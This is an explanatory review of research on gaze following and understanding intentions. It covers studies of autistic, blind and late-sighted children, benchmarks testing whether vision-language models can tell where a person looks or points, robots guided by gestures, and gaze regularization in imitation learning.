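Between 7% and 20% of autistic children's younger siblings are later diagnosed with autism, so researchers can study autism before diagnosis by testing these siblings as babies. *What are you looking at?* (Thorup, Nyström and colleagues, 2021) tested 126 babies at 10, 14 and 18 months, about three-quarters of whom had an autistic older sibling. Each baby sat opposite an adult who had a puppet on either side. The adult called the baby's name, waited for the baby to look, then turned to one of the puppets with an excited "Oj!" In other trials the puppets were gone, and the adult turned just as excitedly to one of the empty holes they had come out of.

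The babies who were later diagnosed with autism turned to the correct side about as often as the others, whether or not there was a puppet. But when the hole was empty, they looked back at the adult after 0.77 seconds on average, compared with 0.97 seconds for babies with no close autistic relatives. Thorup and colleagues suggest that most babies find an empty hole more interesting once someone has looked at it, and that this happens less in babies who turn out to be autistic. If so, these babies follow a person's gaze with less sense that it refers to something.

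This evidence is thin. The difference was barely reliable (p = 0.046), and the researchers had predicted a different one, that these babies would spend less time looking at the empty hole. These babies also didn't differ reliably from siblings who never received a diagnosis. They could even have looked back quickly to check the adult's face for an explanation. The finding that these babies follow gaze normally also depends on the scoring. When the researchers subtracted wrong looks from correct ones instead of taking a percentage, the siblings of autistic children followed gaze less than the comparison babies, whether or not they later received a diagnosis.

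Parsons, Bedford and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Following and Attention to Objects in Infants at Familial Risk*, showed 124 fifteen-month-olds videos of a woman who repeatedly looked at one of two objects and named it. The twelve babies who later received an autism diagnosis looked at the named object for a smaller share of the time than typically developing babies did. They also looked less at the other object, so the result doesn't show that they followed her gaze without caring what it was about. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means looking only at the named object, they averaged 0.45, and babies without autistic siblings averaged 0.39. Parsons and colleagues conclude that these babies distribute their attention differently and have no particular problem with gaze following.

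No group learned the words, so the experiment couldn't test whether the babies used the woman's gaze to work out what she was naming. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* (Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Gliga and colleagues that comes closer to separating gaze following from intention reading. Among children with a higher likelihood of autism, those with poor social skills followed gaze as well as the others but learned few new words from it.

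### Working out where someone is looking

In *Does decreased visual attention to faces underlie difficulties interpreting eye gaze cues* (2020), Griffin and Scherf showed 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic adolescents videos of a woman at a table with six to eight objects on it. She looked into the camera, then at one object for four seconds, and participants had to choose its name from a list of four. Autistic adolescents were right 82% of the time and non-autistic adolescents 89%. With photographs, the figures were 80% and 88%. The autistic adolescents looked at the screen less overall, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the two groups spent similar amounts of time looking at the woman's face and at the object. Griffin and Scherf conclude that autistic adolescents can follow gaze but have difficulty connecting it with the other person's mental state.

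Their results don't establish this. Participants only had to say which object the woman was looking at, which they could do by tracing a line from her eyes. One of the wrong answers was always an object close to the right one, so people who judged the angle slightly less precisely would lose a few points. The difficulty was also small, given that guessing would have scored 25%. Autistic adolescents whose parents rated their social skills more highly did better with the videos, which fits the researchers' interpretation, but they did not do better with the photographs.

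In *Eye-direction detection* (1997), Susan Leekam and colleagues tested separately whether children could work out where someone was looking and whether they tended to look there themselves. In one task, an adult turned her head and eyes, and the researchers recorded whether the child spontaneously looked the same way. In the other, they asked the child what the adult was looking at. Most typically developing children and most children with Down syndrome passed both tasks. Autistic children failed the first task but passed the second. In a further experiment, the autistic children detected small changes in gaze direction as well as their developmental level would predict.

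These children could work out where someone was looking but tended not to unless asked, whereas the babies in the puppet show turned without being asked. The setting may explain much of the difference, because the adult in the puppet show made sure the baby was watching and then exclaimed, and there were only two likely places to look. Most of the eye-tracking studies that Parsons and colleagues review also find that young autistic children look first in the right direction as often as other children do, although they follow gaze less in everyday situations. People are often talking in everyday situations, and *Normal Gaze Cueing in Children with Autism Is Disrupted by Simultaneous Speech* reports that speech interferes with an otherwise typical response to gaze.

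### Inferring what someone was trying to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) devised a test of understanding intentions that requires no language or gaze following. He gave forty 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that could be pulled apart, a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it, and a box with a button that had to be pushed with a stick. One group first saw an adult use each object successfully. A second group saw the adult try three times and fail, such as when his hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell or the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult didn't look frustrated or say what he was trying to do. A third group saw him handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

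Children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five actions, and those who had seen successes completed 3.8. The other two groups averaged 1.0 and 1.2. The children who had seen failures needed little trial and error, taking about five seconds to complete an action, compared with four for those who had seen it succeed. They did what the adult had meant to do without ever having seen him do it, whereas a learner that only copied his movements would have let its hand slip off the dumbbell.

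In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a woman or a mechanical device with pincers fail to pull the dumbbell apart. 60% of those who watched the woman then pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Meltzoff concludes that children this age interpret people's actions, but not those of objects, in terms of goals and intentions. He leaves open whether they think of intentions as mental states that cause actions. No group saw the device succeed, so the experiment also does not rule out that children are less inclined to copy a machine whatever it does.

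Carpenter, Pennington and Rogers (2001), in *Understanding of others' intentions in children with autism*, gave a version of this task to autistic children aged two and a half to five and to children with other developmental delays. They found no reliable difference between the groups on any measure of understanding intentions. Some results suggested that the autistic children's understanding was slightly less complex, but any difficulty was smaller than the difficulty autistic children usually have with tests of other people's beliefs.

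Autistic children of this age typically share attention less than others, so the result suggests that children can understand intentions without the usual amount of shared attention, which would be a problem for the rich view. But the comparison group had delays too, so the result shows only that autism added no detectable difficulty of its own. The task also makes the goal fairly obvious, since beads that keep landing beside a cylinder seem to belong inside it. Csibra could say that children need only connect the action with an outcome, without thinking about what the adult intends.

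*Intact and Impaired Mechanisms of Action Understanding in Autism* (Vivanti and colleagues, 2011) tested the same 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic children on different clues to intention. The autistic children took physical constraints into account when working out the logic of an action, and they used the person's emotional expressions to infer intentions much as the other children did. But they had marked difficulty attending to and interpreting a head turn. This fits Csibra's distinction between a system for outcomes and a system for the objects people refer to. The difficulty did not extend to all social information, since emotional expressions are also social. However, a child who doesn't notice a head turn can't interpret it, so the difficulty may lie in attention rather than understanding.

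How well autistic children infer a goal also depends on the goal. According to Marsh, Pearson and colleagues (2014), Falck-Ytter found that autistic five-year-olds looked ahead to where a hand was going as quickly as other children and adults did. But in an experiment by Senju and colleagues, autistic participants did not look ahead when the prediction depended on someone's false belief. *Vitality form expression in autism* describes an experiment by Boria and colleagues in which autistic children could tell that someone was taking a glass, but had more difficulty telling whether the person meant to drink from it or move it away. In the kitchen example, this would be like seeing that the woman is picking up the mug without knowing whether she will make tea or wash it.

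### Learning a word from where the speaker looks

A child who hears a new word can often work out what it refers to from the speaker's gaze. Preissler and Carey (2005), in *The role of inferences about referential intent in word learning*, tested 20 autistic children, who averaged nearly eight years old, and 20 toddlers of about two who understood roughly the same number of words. Each child played with an unfamiliar toy while the experimenter held another. In one condition, the experimenter looked at the child's toy and said a made-up word such as "peri". In the other, she looked at her own toy and said "toma". She then put both toys in a bag with two familiar objects and asked the child to find the object she had named.

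A second experiment gave the same autistic children and a new group of toddlers a problem they could solve without following anyone's gaze. Each child saw a familiar object, such as a duck, next to an unfamiliar one, such as an air pump, and the experimenter asked for the "blicket". A child who knows the word "duck" can work out that the blicket is probably the other object.

| | Autistic children | Toddlers |
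|---|---|---|
| Chose the right toy when the speaker looked at the child's toy | 67% | 85% |
| Chose the right toy when the speaker looked at her own toy | 39% | 80% |
| Looked at the speaker's eyes when the toys differed | 3 of 18 | 19 of 20 |
| Chose the unfamiliar thing when they knew the other's name | 82% | 79% |

Only three of the 18 autistic children looked at the speaker's eyes, so most of them didn't have the information they needed. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have understood that her gaze showed what she meant, and the 39% doesn't establish that autistic children follow gaze without understanding this.

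Preissler and Carey also suggest that the autistic children tended to attach the word to whatever they were looking at themselves, because they chose their own toy 64% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four objects. But the children never chose either of the familiar objects, so they were choosing between two toys, and guessing would produce 50%. They chose their own toy 23 of 36 times, which isn't reliably more than half, so many of them may have been guessing.

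The last row of the table shows that children can learn what a word refers to without inferring the speaker's intention. Preissler and Carey think a single process probably explains both groups' success, but they acknowledge that the groups could have made the same choice by different methods, with the toddlers thinking "if she had wanted the duck, she would have said so" and the autistic children using a rule about names.

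In *Anticipation of Action Intentions in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2012), autistic and non-autistic participants watched a head turn towards them, with its eyes pointing either ahead of the turn or behind it, and anticipated how the movement would continue. They also watched a turning cylinder with markings that had the same geometry as the eyes. Eye direction influenced both groups, but the markings influenced only the autistic participants. This suggests that the autistic participants may have been responding to the geometry, while the others were responding to a person looking. A test using only the head might have missed this difference.

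### Contrary results and the double empathy problem

Melissa Allen, who had published the word-learning study under the name Preissler, later got a different result. In *Referent selection in children with Autism Spectrum Condition and intellectual disabilities*, Field, Lewis and Allen (2019) showed 78 children videos of a man who named one of two new objects while he looked at it, pointed at it, or did both. In half of the tests, the objects swapped places before the children chose, so remembering where the man had looked or pointed would have led them to the wrong one. The 27 autistic children did as well as typically developing children with similar language skills. The children with intellectual disabilities but not autism failed to learn from deliberate pointing and had trouble when the objects swapped places.

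Field and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting failure had tested autistic children aged seven to nine whose language was like a two-year-old's. Studies reporting success had generally tested children whose language was more advanced or closer to typical for their age. Citing Parish-Morris and colleagues (2007) among others, Field and colleagues therefore expected language to matter more than age, but found that success in learning from gaze was related to age instead. Either way, the general claim that autistic children can't use gaze to learn words is false.

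Results for autistic adults vary too. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* reports that autistic adults had no particular difficulty judging how things look from another person's position. But Jording, Hartz and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired recognition of interactive intentions in adults with autism spectrum disorder*, found that autistic adults had more difficulty recognising when someone intended to interact, and that differences in visual attention, eye contact and joint attention did not explain this. Averages can also hide a lot of variation. In Griffin and Scherf's study, time spent looking at faces varied more among autistic adolescents than among the others.

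Most of these experiments test how well autistic people read non-autistic people. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that the two groups often misread each other because they experience the world and express themselves differently. He called this the double empathy problem. On this view, a low score may reflect a mismatch between two people more than a deficit in one of them. Researchers could test this by using autistic actors and comparing how well both groups read them. The argument is most convincing for conversation and expressive behaviour. It is less clear how it would explain Vivanti's results, in which autistic children had trouble with head turns but used emotional expressions in the usual way.

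### Growing up without sight

People blind from birth provide the clearest evidence that understanding intentions doesn't require gaze following. They have never followed anyone's gaze, yet as adults they teach, negotiate and keep secrets, which all require a good understanding of what other people want and know.

This doesn't refute the rich view, because joint attention doesn't require sight either. A blind child and her father can have joint attention in the strict sense when they both have their hands on a toy drum, feel each other tapping it, and talk about the noise. Her father may need to learn different signs of her interest, such as a hand that stops moving or a head that turns to bring an ear closer. If this takes time, she may also understand some things about people later. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues argue that development can reach the same result by several routes. The development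 of blind children is therefore evidence against the claim that children need to follow gaze, but not against the claim that they need to share attention in some way.

Gaze following seems to depend a good deal on experience. Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, studied Ethiopian children whose cataracts had left them nearly blind from infancy until surgery at about age eleven. The children touched the nose of a face on a screen. Its eyes or head then moved to one side, and a balloon appeared on the same side or the other for them to touch. The table shows how many milliseconds faster they were when the balloon appeared on the side the eyes or head had moved to.

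| | Head turned | Only the eyes moved |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery in late childhood | 60 | 1.5 |
| Surgery within months of birth | 30 | 40 |
| Never had cataracts | 42 | 52 |

Poor eyesight after surgery doesn't explain the 1.5 figure. The researchers included only children who could see the eyes move, and they blurred the pictures for the children who had never had cataracts. They also asked ten of the late-treated children directly which of two balloons the face was looking at. All ten did better than chance when the head turned, but only three did when just the eyes moved.

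Zohary and colleagues explain this with a computer model that learns gaze direction from hand movements. People usually look at an object as they pick it up, so whenever a hand sets an object moving, the model links the appearance of the person's face with the direction of the object. This worked even with very blurred video, which shows the direction of the head but not of the eyes, so the children could have learned to follow heads before their surgery. In a related simulation, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise faces in very blurred pictures and then in sharper ones. Its internal activity then distinguished eyes looking left from eyes looking right 72% of the time, although nobody had trained it to. The children's improved sight should likewise have given them enough information to follow eyes, but they hadn't learned to use it.

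Unlike other babies, sighted babies with blind parents get little information from their parents' eyes about where interesting things are. Senju, Vernetti and colleagues studied 14 of these babies from the age of six months in *Early Social Experience Affects the Development of Eye Gaze Processing* (2015). Zohary and colleagues report that such babies look less than other babies do at an adult's eyes and at whatever the adult is looking at, and that the difference grows by about their first birthday. The reward account would predict this.

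Movement can help newly sighted people follow gaze. Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues tested eight people in India, aged 7 to 20, who had been treated for cataracts. The participants heard an object's name in a foreign language and had to choose among four objects, using a picture of a man looking at the right one. A month after surgery, five participants chose correctly on 26 of 80 trials, when guessing would give about 20. They did better when they saw videos of the man turning his head, and kept the improvement when they went back to still pictures. One participant went from 5 correct answers out of 16 (31%) to more than 80%. The experimenter had told them that the man would give a clue, so the improvement shows that they learned to use the clue, not that they inferred his intention. The researchers expect that a moving arrow could also work.

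Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues mention further work in which newly sighted children looked at the other person's face less often than other children did, but were as good at giving listeners enough information to identify an object. For instance, they asked for "the small cup" when there were two cups. A child might say "small" just because the difference in size is obvious, so this is only modest evidence that the children were thinking about what the listener needed to know.

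Gaining sight late seems to make it harder to understand people by watching them. In *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025) asked 28 late-sighted children whether people in various scenes were being friendly or aggressive. The children did better than chance but worse than sighted children of similar ages. They presumably know what aggression is, and might recognise it easily from voices. Naveh and colleagues tested whether they could recognise it by sight, which is a narrower ability than understanding what people intend.

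### What carries over to machines

It is fairly clear that people can understand intentions while following gaze little or not at all. The other half of a double dissociation, following gaze well without understanding what the gaze is about, is much less clearly established in autistic or blind people, because many apparent examples could reflect where people directed their attention or how precisely they judged an angle. Robots that learn to follow gaze from reward are better evidence that this is possible.

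An autistic child who doesn't look where an adult is looking still has purposes of her own and can often tell what someone else was trying to do. Autistic people are therefore a poor model for a program that finds gaze targets but does not represent purposes. Studies of people also can't show whether training a neural network on human gaze will help it infer goals. A blind child learns about intentions from years of acting, touching and talking with people who respond to her, and a network may have had no comparable experience.

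The experimental methods carry over better. Researchers can check whether a system's answer depends on the person's eyes, as Preissler and Carey did when they recorded where the children looked. Researchers can also replace the head with a cylinder, or provide another way to reach the answer, to find out what the system responds to. Testing whether a system uses the information it has is also worthwhile, because Zohary's network could distinguish the direction of people's eyes without having learned what that direction was useful for.

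A machine that infers goals from gaze must also take into account whose gaze it is. In the earlier example, someone making tea looked at the kettle with probability 0.6, and someone clearing the table did so with probability 0.1. Suppose the woman at the table is blind and finds the kettle by touch, so her eyes never turn to it. A machine that started with both goals equally likely and used these figures would count the missing look as evidence that she was clearing up. It would lower the probability of tea from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, even though the missing look is not evidence of either goal. An autistic person who looks away to concentrate could cause the same error.

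## Whether machines can tell what a person is looking at or pointing to

To learn anything from a person's gaze, a machine must first work out what the person is looking at. Most programs built for this do nothing else, and they now do about as well as people. More recently, researchers have also tested vision-language models (VLMs), general-purpose models that take images or video together with text and answer in text. When researchers first tested a large number of VLMs, most did no better than guessing. Newer ones do much better, but none has yet caught up in published tests.

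### From a head to a heatmap

*Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a dedicated gaze-following model, which has two branches. One receives a close-up of the person's head and estimates which way the person is looking. The other receives the whole scene and picks out things someone might look at. The model combines their outputs into a heatmap, a grid laid over the picture with a number in each cell for how likely the person is to be looking there. The cell with the highest number is the model's answer.

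Suppose the mug and the kettle stand close together. The first branch uses the woman's head to give the mug 0.45, the kettle 0.45 and the cloth 0.10. The second branch gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because people in the training pictures looked at mugs more often. If the model multiplied each object's two numbers and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, the mug would get 65%, the kettle 33% and the cloth 2%. Real networks learn a more complicated way to combine the branches, but they can also rely on what people usually look at. This often gives the right answer, so a model can find the right object without determining exactly where her eyes point.

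Later designs added estimates of depth or body posture. Gaze-LLE dropped the two branches, and its designers instead attached a small decoder to a large, general-purpose image network, which they left unchanged. Ye and colleagues kept separate branches for head and scene but let them exchange information, and trained the whole network on gaze. Their model beats human judges on most measures, and they also made smaller versions that run fast enough for robots.

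Error is usually measured as the distance between the model's point and the correct one, on a scale where the picture is one unit wide and one unit high. In GazeFollow, a widely used set of photographs, the "correct" points are the judgements of people who looked at the photographs. A single human judge differs from the others by 0.096 on average, and by 11 degrees in direction. MTGS, the best specialised model in Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues' comparison, is off by 0.094 and 11 degrees. "Human-level" therefore means that the model agrees with these judges about as well as another person would, and they could all be wrong about what the person in the photograph was looking at.

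### Asking a general model

A VLM needs no special branches, because a user can simply type the question. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues gave each model the coordinates of a rectangle around a person's head and asked for two things: the probability that the person was looking at something inside the picture, and the coordinates of the target. They tried four versions of the prompt on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B:

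- With a plain question, its average error was 0.332.
- When they also suggested a step-by-step analysis, it fell to 0.244.
- When they spelled out the steps, it fell to 0.224. The model had to describe the scene, identify what the person was doing, judge the direction of the head and eyes, and list possible targets.
- With two worked examples as well, it fell to 0.215.

A poor score can therefore partly reflect how researchers asked the question.

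The third prompt also creates a problem for inferring purposes from the answer. If the model first infers that the woman is making tea, and from this that she is looking at the kettle, her gaze is no longer independent evidence that she is making tea. The man across the table learned something from her gaze because he saw where she was looking before he decided what it meant. A test that scores only the location can't show whether a model did the same.

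### The study of 111 models

Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025). They took 900 photographs of an actor at a table with two, three or four objects on it, then asked 111 models and 65 people to choose from a list which object the actor was looking at. Guessing would be right about 42% of the time. People were right 91% of the time, but 94 of the models did no better than chance. Even the five models the researchers studied more closely, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right only about half the time.

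People and models also made different kinds of errors. When people were wrong, they tended to choose the object next to the correct one, as they would if they had misjudged an angle. Across all 111 models, wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the objects, though a few items, such as a doll, were chosen slightly more often. Some prompts in this part of the study required the models to answer and allowed them to choose at random if they couldn't determine the answer, which may have encouraged guessing.

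The five better models must have been using something in the picture that indicated a rough direction, rather than just guessing. Their accuracy moved toward chance when there were more objects on the table and, for all but one of them, when the objects were closer together. It hardly depended on which objects were there or how the researchers phrased the question.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the direction of the head. People did worse with photographs taken from the side, where it is harder to judge the angle of the eyes. The researchers found no such drop in the models, as they would expect if the models weren't using the eyes. This explanation is plausible, since the children in Zohary's study who gained their sight late also followed heads but not eyes. But it is only a hypothesis, because the evidence for it is the absence of an effect, and the researchers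 calculated that this was the one effect their sample was too small to detect reliably. A direct test would keep the actor's head still and move only the eyes, as Doherty and colleagues did with children.

If the hypothesis is right, it also affects how to interpret scores on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues point out that in many ordinary photographs, the direction of the head is enough to find what the person is looking at, so a model could score well on those photographs without using the eyes. Such a model would fail when someone glances sideways at a kettle while facing a mug.

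Newer models did no better than older ones in this study, and larger models did no better than smaller ones, at least up to 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations", but later results make that unlikely.

### What training on gaze changed

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, December 2025) turned the GazeFollow photographs into 489,000 questions and answers about what a person is looking at, the direction of their gaze (one of eight), and the point in the picture they are looking at. Some questions describe the person so vaguely that the right response is to call the question ambiguous. On a sample of 1,000, GPT-5 gave the right direction 44% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%.

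The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B by training it further on examples of the task. On the full test set, its average error in direction fell from 58 degrees to 9, and its average distance from the target fell from 0.281 to 0.067. They did not change its architecture, so its earlier errors came from a lack of training on gaze.

Its descriptions of the target improved much less, from 0.564 to 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because a larger Qwen model wrote the reference descriptions and graded the answers, and it may have scored phrasing like its own more highly. The direction and distance scores don't have this problem.

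In the same paper, Wang, Cui and colleagues also trained a version of the model only on describing targets. It scored 0.598 on that task, almost as high as the fully trained model, but its answers about direction were off by 39 degrees on average. It may have learned a shortcut, naming the sort of thing people look at without working out where the particular person was looking. Alternatively, it may just have lacked practice with questions about direction.

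In May 2026, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues compared newer general models with a specialised one on 1,000 GazeFollow pictures. They also tested whether models could detect when two people were looking at the same thing, which they call "shared attention". This is not joint attention in the strict sense. The F1 score in the last column combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

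| Model | Average distance from target | Average error in direction | F1 for two people looking at the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialised) | 0.096 | 11.0° | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.107 | 14.2° | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.131 | 16.4° | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 0.164 | 22.4° | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.211 | 29.9° | 0.63 |

A small model with the right training came closer to the target than much stronger general models. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues conclude that general models are nearer to the specialised one on social questions than on finding the exact point, perhaps because they have learned a lot about social situations. This is convincing for whether two people are looking at each other, where ChatGPT scored 0.88 and MTGS 0.90. It is less convincing for the last column of the table. The correct answer was yes in half of those test cases,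 so a model that always answered yes would score 0.67, not far below Gemini's 0.73. The models were at least using the pictures on the social questions, because their performance dropped almost to chance when the researchers removed the image and left only the head positions.

### The newest models tested

The most recent comparison, *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), tested 33 VLMs on about 8,000 questions. It also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a very small VLM, on 303,000 other questions. During training, the model had to predict the depth of the scene, the outline of the person's head and a heatmap of the target, as well as answer the question. The table compares the fine-tuned model with three leading general models and the original Qwen3-VL-2B.

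| Model | Average distance from target | Chose the right description of the target | Chose the right direction out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookAnything | 0.094 | 76% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.131 | 61% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.176 | 51% | 57% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.241 | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.387 | 39% | 24% |

LookAnything had an advantage because its training questions came largely from the same collections of pictures as the test. But it also did better than specialised models on two collections it had never seen, one filmed in operating theatres. General models are improving too, so the lack of progress that Zhang and colleagues reported didn't last. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right direction 58% of the time on this test, compared with 79% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

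Tang and colleagues say that the main weakness of general models is locating things precisely, but some of their evidence looks unreliable. The boxes Gemini 3.1 Pro drew around targets overlapped the correct ones by only 3% on average, and its boxes around the heads of the people looking by only 4%. Heads are easy to find, and the same model scored about 80 out of 100 at locating objects from a description in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026). A mix-up over the coordinate format may explain the low overlap.

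The newest models may score higher than this, but a search of recent preprints found no results on gaze or pointing for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues tested the slightly older GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on 34 visual abilities, which did not include following gaze. GPT-6 Astra did very well on several abilities that gaze following draws on. It scored 93 at locating an object from a description, compared with 96 for people, and matched people at reasoning about positions in a picture. At locating the parts of a person's body, it scored 75, compared with 84 for a specialised model and 20 for Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably do better on gaze than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the study can't show by how much, or whether it uses people's eyes to judge where they are looking.

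None of the gaze tests asks why the person is looking.

### Following a finger

Pointing is in some ways easier to follow than gaze, since a hand is larger than an eye and people hold it out to be seen. *VistaRef* (2026) describes a specialised model that treats a pointing gesture as a line. The model estimates the coordinates of the hand's root and tip, extends the line between them, and searches along that line for the object. If the root is at (100, 400) and the tip at (150, 350), the line continues through (200, 300) and (250, 250), and a mug at either place could be the target. In a flat picture the line crosses things at very different distances, so the model combines it with the appearance of the hand and the scene.

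Several groups have built tests for assistants in smart glasses, where the pointing hand is the wearer's own. Most of the examples in one test, *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026), are simulated (10,567 synthetic samples and 1,162 real ones). *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, March 2026) uses only real videos. It has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 short clips, including "What is this?" and questions about how many more objects of the same kind there are. Guessing would score 26% on average. GPT-4o scored 47%, GPT-5 63% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 68%. The paper reports no human score.

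Choi and colleagues also gave models data on the hand's position. A separate program estimates the 3D positions of 21 points on the hand, and a small network turns these 63 numbers into one extra input per video frame. With one 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy at identifying the object from 66% to 69%, and adding the hand input raised it to 75%. This is good evidence that the model's errors came partly from difficulty extracting the hand's position from the video, as well as from lack of training on such questions. The best version, with 14 billion parameters, scored 68.1% overall, which is 5.4 points more than the model it was built on but only 0.6 more than Qwen3-VL-32B without special training.

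One of the six question categories, "feedback", comes closer to testing whether a model knows why someone is pointing. Choi and colleagues define feedback questions as being about an object's function or its relevance to the user's goal. GPT-5 got 78% of these right, compared with 76% of the questions that only asked it to identify the object. But feedback questions had two possible answers on average, while identification questions had five. If GPT-5 guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to about 56% of the feedback questions and 70% of the identification questions. A model may also be able to answer a feedback question because it knows what an object is for, without working out what this user wants with it.

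### Whether models need the hand at all

In *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a narrower task using EgoPoint-Ground, a March 2026 dataset of about 15,300 real and synthetic pictures. The model receives a picture, a box around the pointing hand and a vague phrase such as "that boy", and has to draw a box around the target. An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover.

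On real pictures, people were right 92% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the unmodified models tested, was right 70% of the time. All the models were open. The researchers then had a Qwen3-VL model work out first which way the hand points, then what lies along that line, and finally which of those things fits the words. This raised accuracy to 82% without further training.

They also tried leaving information out. The results for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B are revealing:

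| Information given with the picture | Qwen3-VL-4B | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hand box and vague phrase | 70% | 91% |
| Vague phrase only | 68% | 93% |
| Hand box only | 61% | 92% |
| Neither | 57% | not reported |

People did equally well without the phrase, so seeing the hand was enough for them. The model lost nine points without the phrase but only two without the hand box. With neither, it still found the target more than half the time. The hand was visible in every picture, so the model may have followed the finger without either. It may also have chosen whatever was most prominent, since people tend to aim their glasses at what they are pointing to, and the pictures averaged fewer than three candidate objects. Li and colleagues could test this by erasing the hand or editing it to point at something else.

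In a second task, models had to answer questions about the target, such as what the boy is wearing. The best model got 54% of these right on real pictures, and people got 88%. In both tasks, the correct answer did not depend on why the person was pointing at the boy.

### When a robot has to act on the gesture

Pointing is useful for instructing robots because it is tedious to describe one block among several of the same colour. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that lets users do this. It uses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. The user can instruct the robot in words, in words with a gesture ("pick up this block"), or with a gesture alone.

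The "gesture" is a tap on a tablet that shows the robot's view of the table. A separate program, SAM 2, outlines the tapped object and tracks it as it moves, so the robot never has to interpret a hand. The tablet removes the hardest part of the problem, as did the printed marker that let the robot Simon detect its students' pointing.

Taps guided the robot better than words when the objects or instructions were unfamiliar. When the robot had to put away kinds of stuffed toy it had not been trained on, it succeeded in all 12 attempts with taps, with or without words, and in 2 of 12 with words alone. When the instructions for picking up a block used unfamiliar colours or positions, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with taps alone and 3 of 16 with words. With familiar instructions, though, a version trained only on words did better, succeeding in 17 of 24 attempts compared with 11 for taps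 alone.

Knowing which object the user means doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on it. In one simulation, Yanagida and colleagues set out eight identical bowls and used the simulator's own data to mark objects exactly. When the user only gestured, the marks showed the right bowl and where to put it. When the user also gave words, the mark instead showed another object, mentioned as a landmark for finding the bowl. A red box was the best of the four ways of showing marks to the model, raising the success rate by 11 points for gestures alone and 16 for gestures with words. The other three methods never added more than 6 points, because the robot often picked up the wrong bowl.

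The robot also doesn't have to work out why the user tapped something. When the user gives only taps, the first marks the object to pick up and the second marks where to put it. The written instruction is always "follow visual instruction", and the robot learned in training what that means. Unlike the eighteen-month-olds who either tidied a toy away or stacked it, the robot never has to choose between two purposes for the same gesture.

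## Whether training a machine to attend like a person improves what it learns

Gaze regularization uses recordings of human gaze only during training, so the finished robot needs only its usual sensors, unlike a system that receives its user's gaze while it is working. The method is meant to correct a common fault in imitation learning, where a network can copy someone's actions while relying on the wrong cues.

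### Braking because a light is on

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) explains the fault with an example adapted from a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. A camera inside a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network learns to predict the driver's actions from the film. It could learn to brake for red traffic lights, but it can match the recordings about as well by braking whenever the dashboard light is on. This rule fails when the network drives by itself, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network treats something that merely accompanies an action as the reason for it.

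The driver was presumably watching the traffic light, and gaze regularization uses this information by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = action error + λ × (1/M) Σ_j (a_j − g_j)²

Here a_j is the network's activity at point j of the picture, g_j is the value of the human gaze map there, M is the number of points, and λ is the weight given to the mismatch. Banayeeanzade and colleagues make the gaze map by placing a blurred spot where the person was looking and fainter spots where they looked just before and after.

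Suppose the picture has only three parts, and the driver's gaze map is 0.7 on the traffic light, 0.3 on the road and 0 on the dashboard. A network that relies on the dashboard might have activity of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on those parts, which gives a mismatch of about 0.29. A network that relies on the traffic light might have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a mismatch of less than 0.01. If both networks predict the recorded actions equally well, only the gaze term favours the second.

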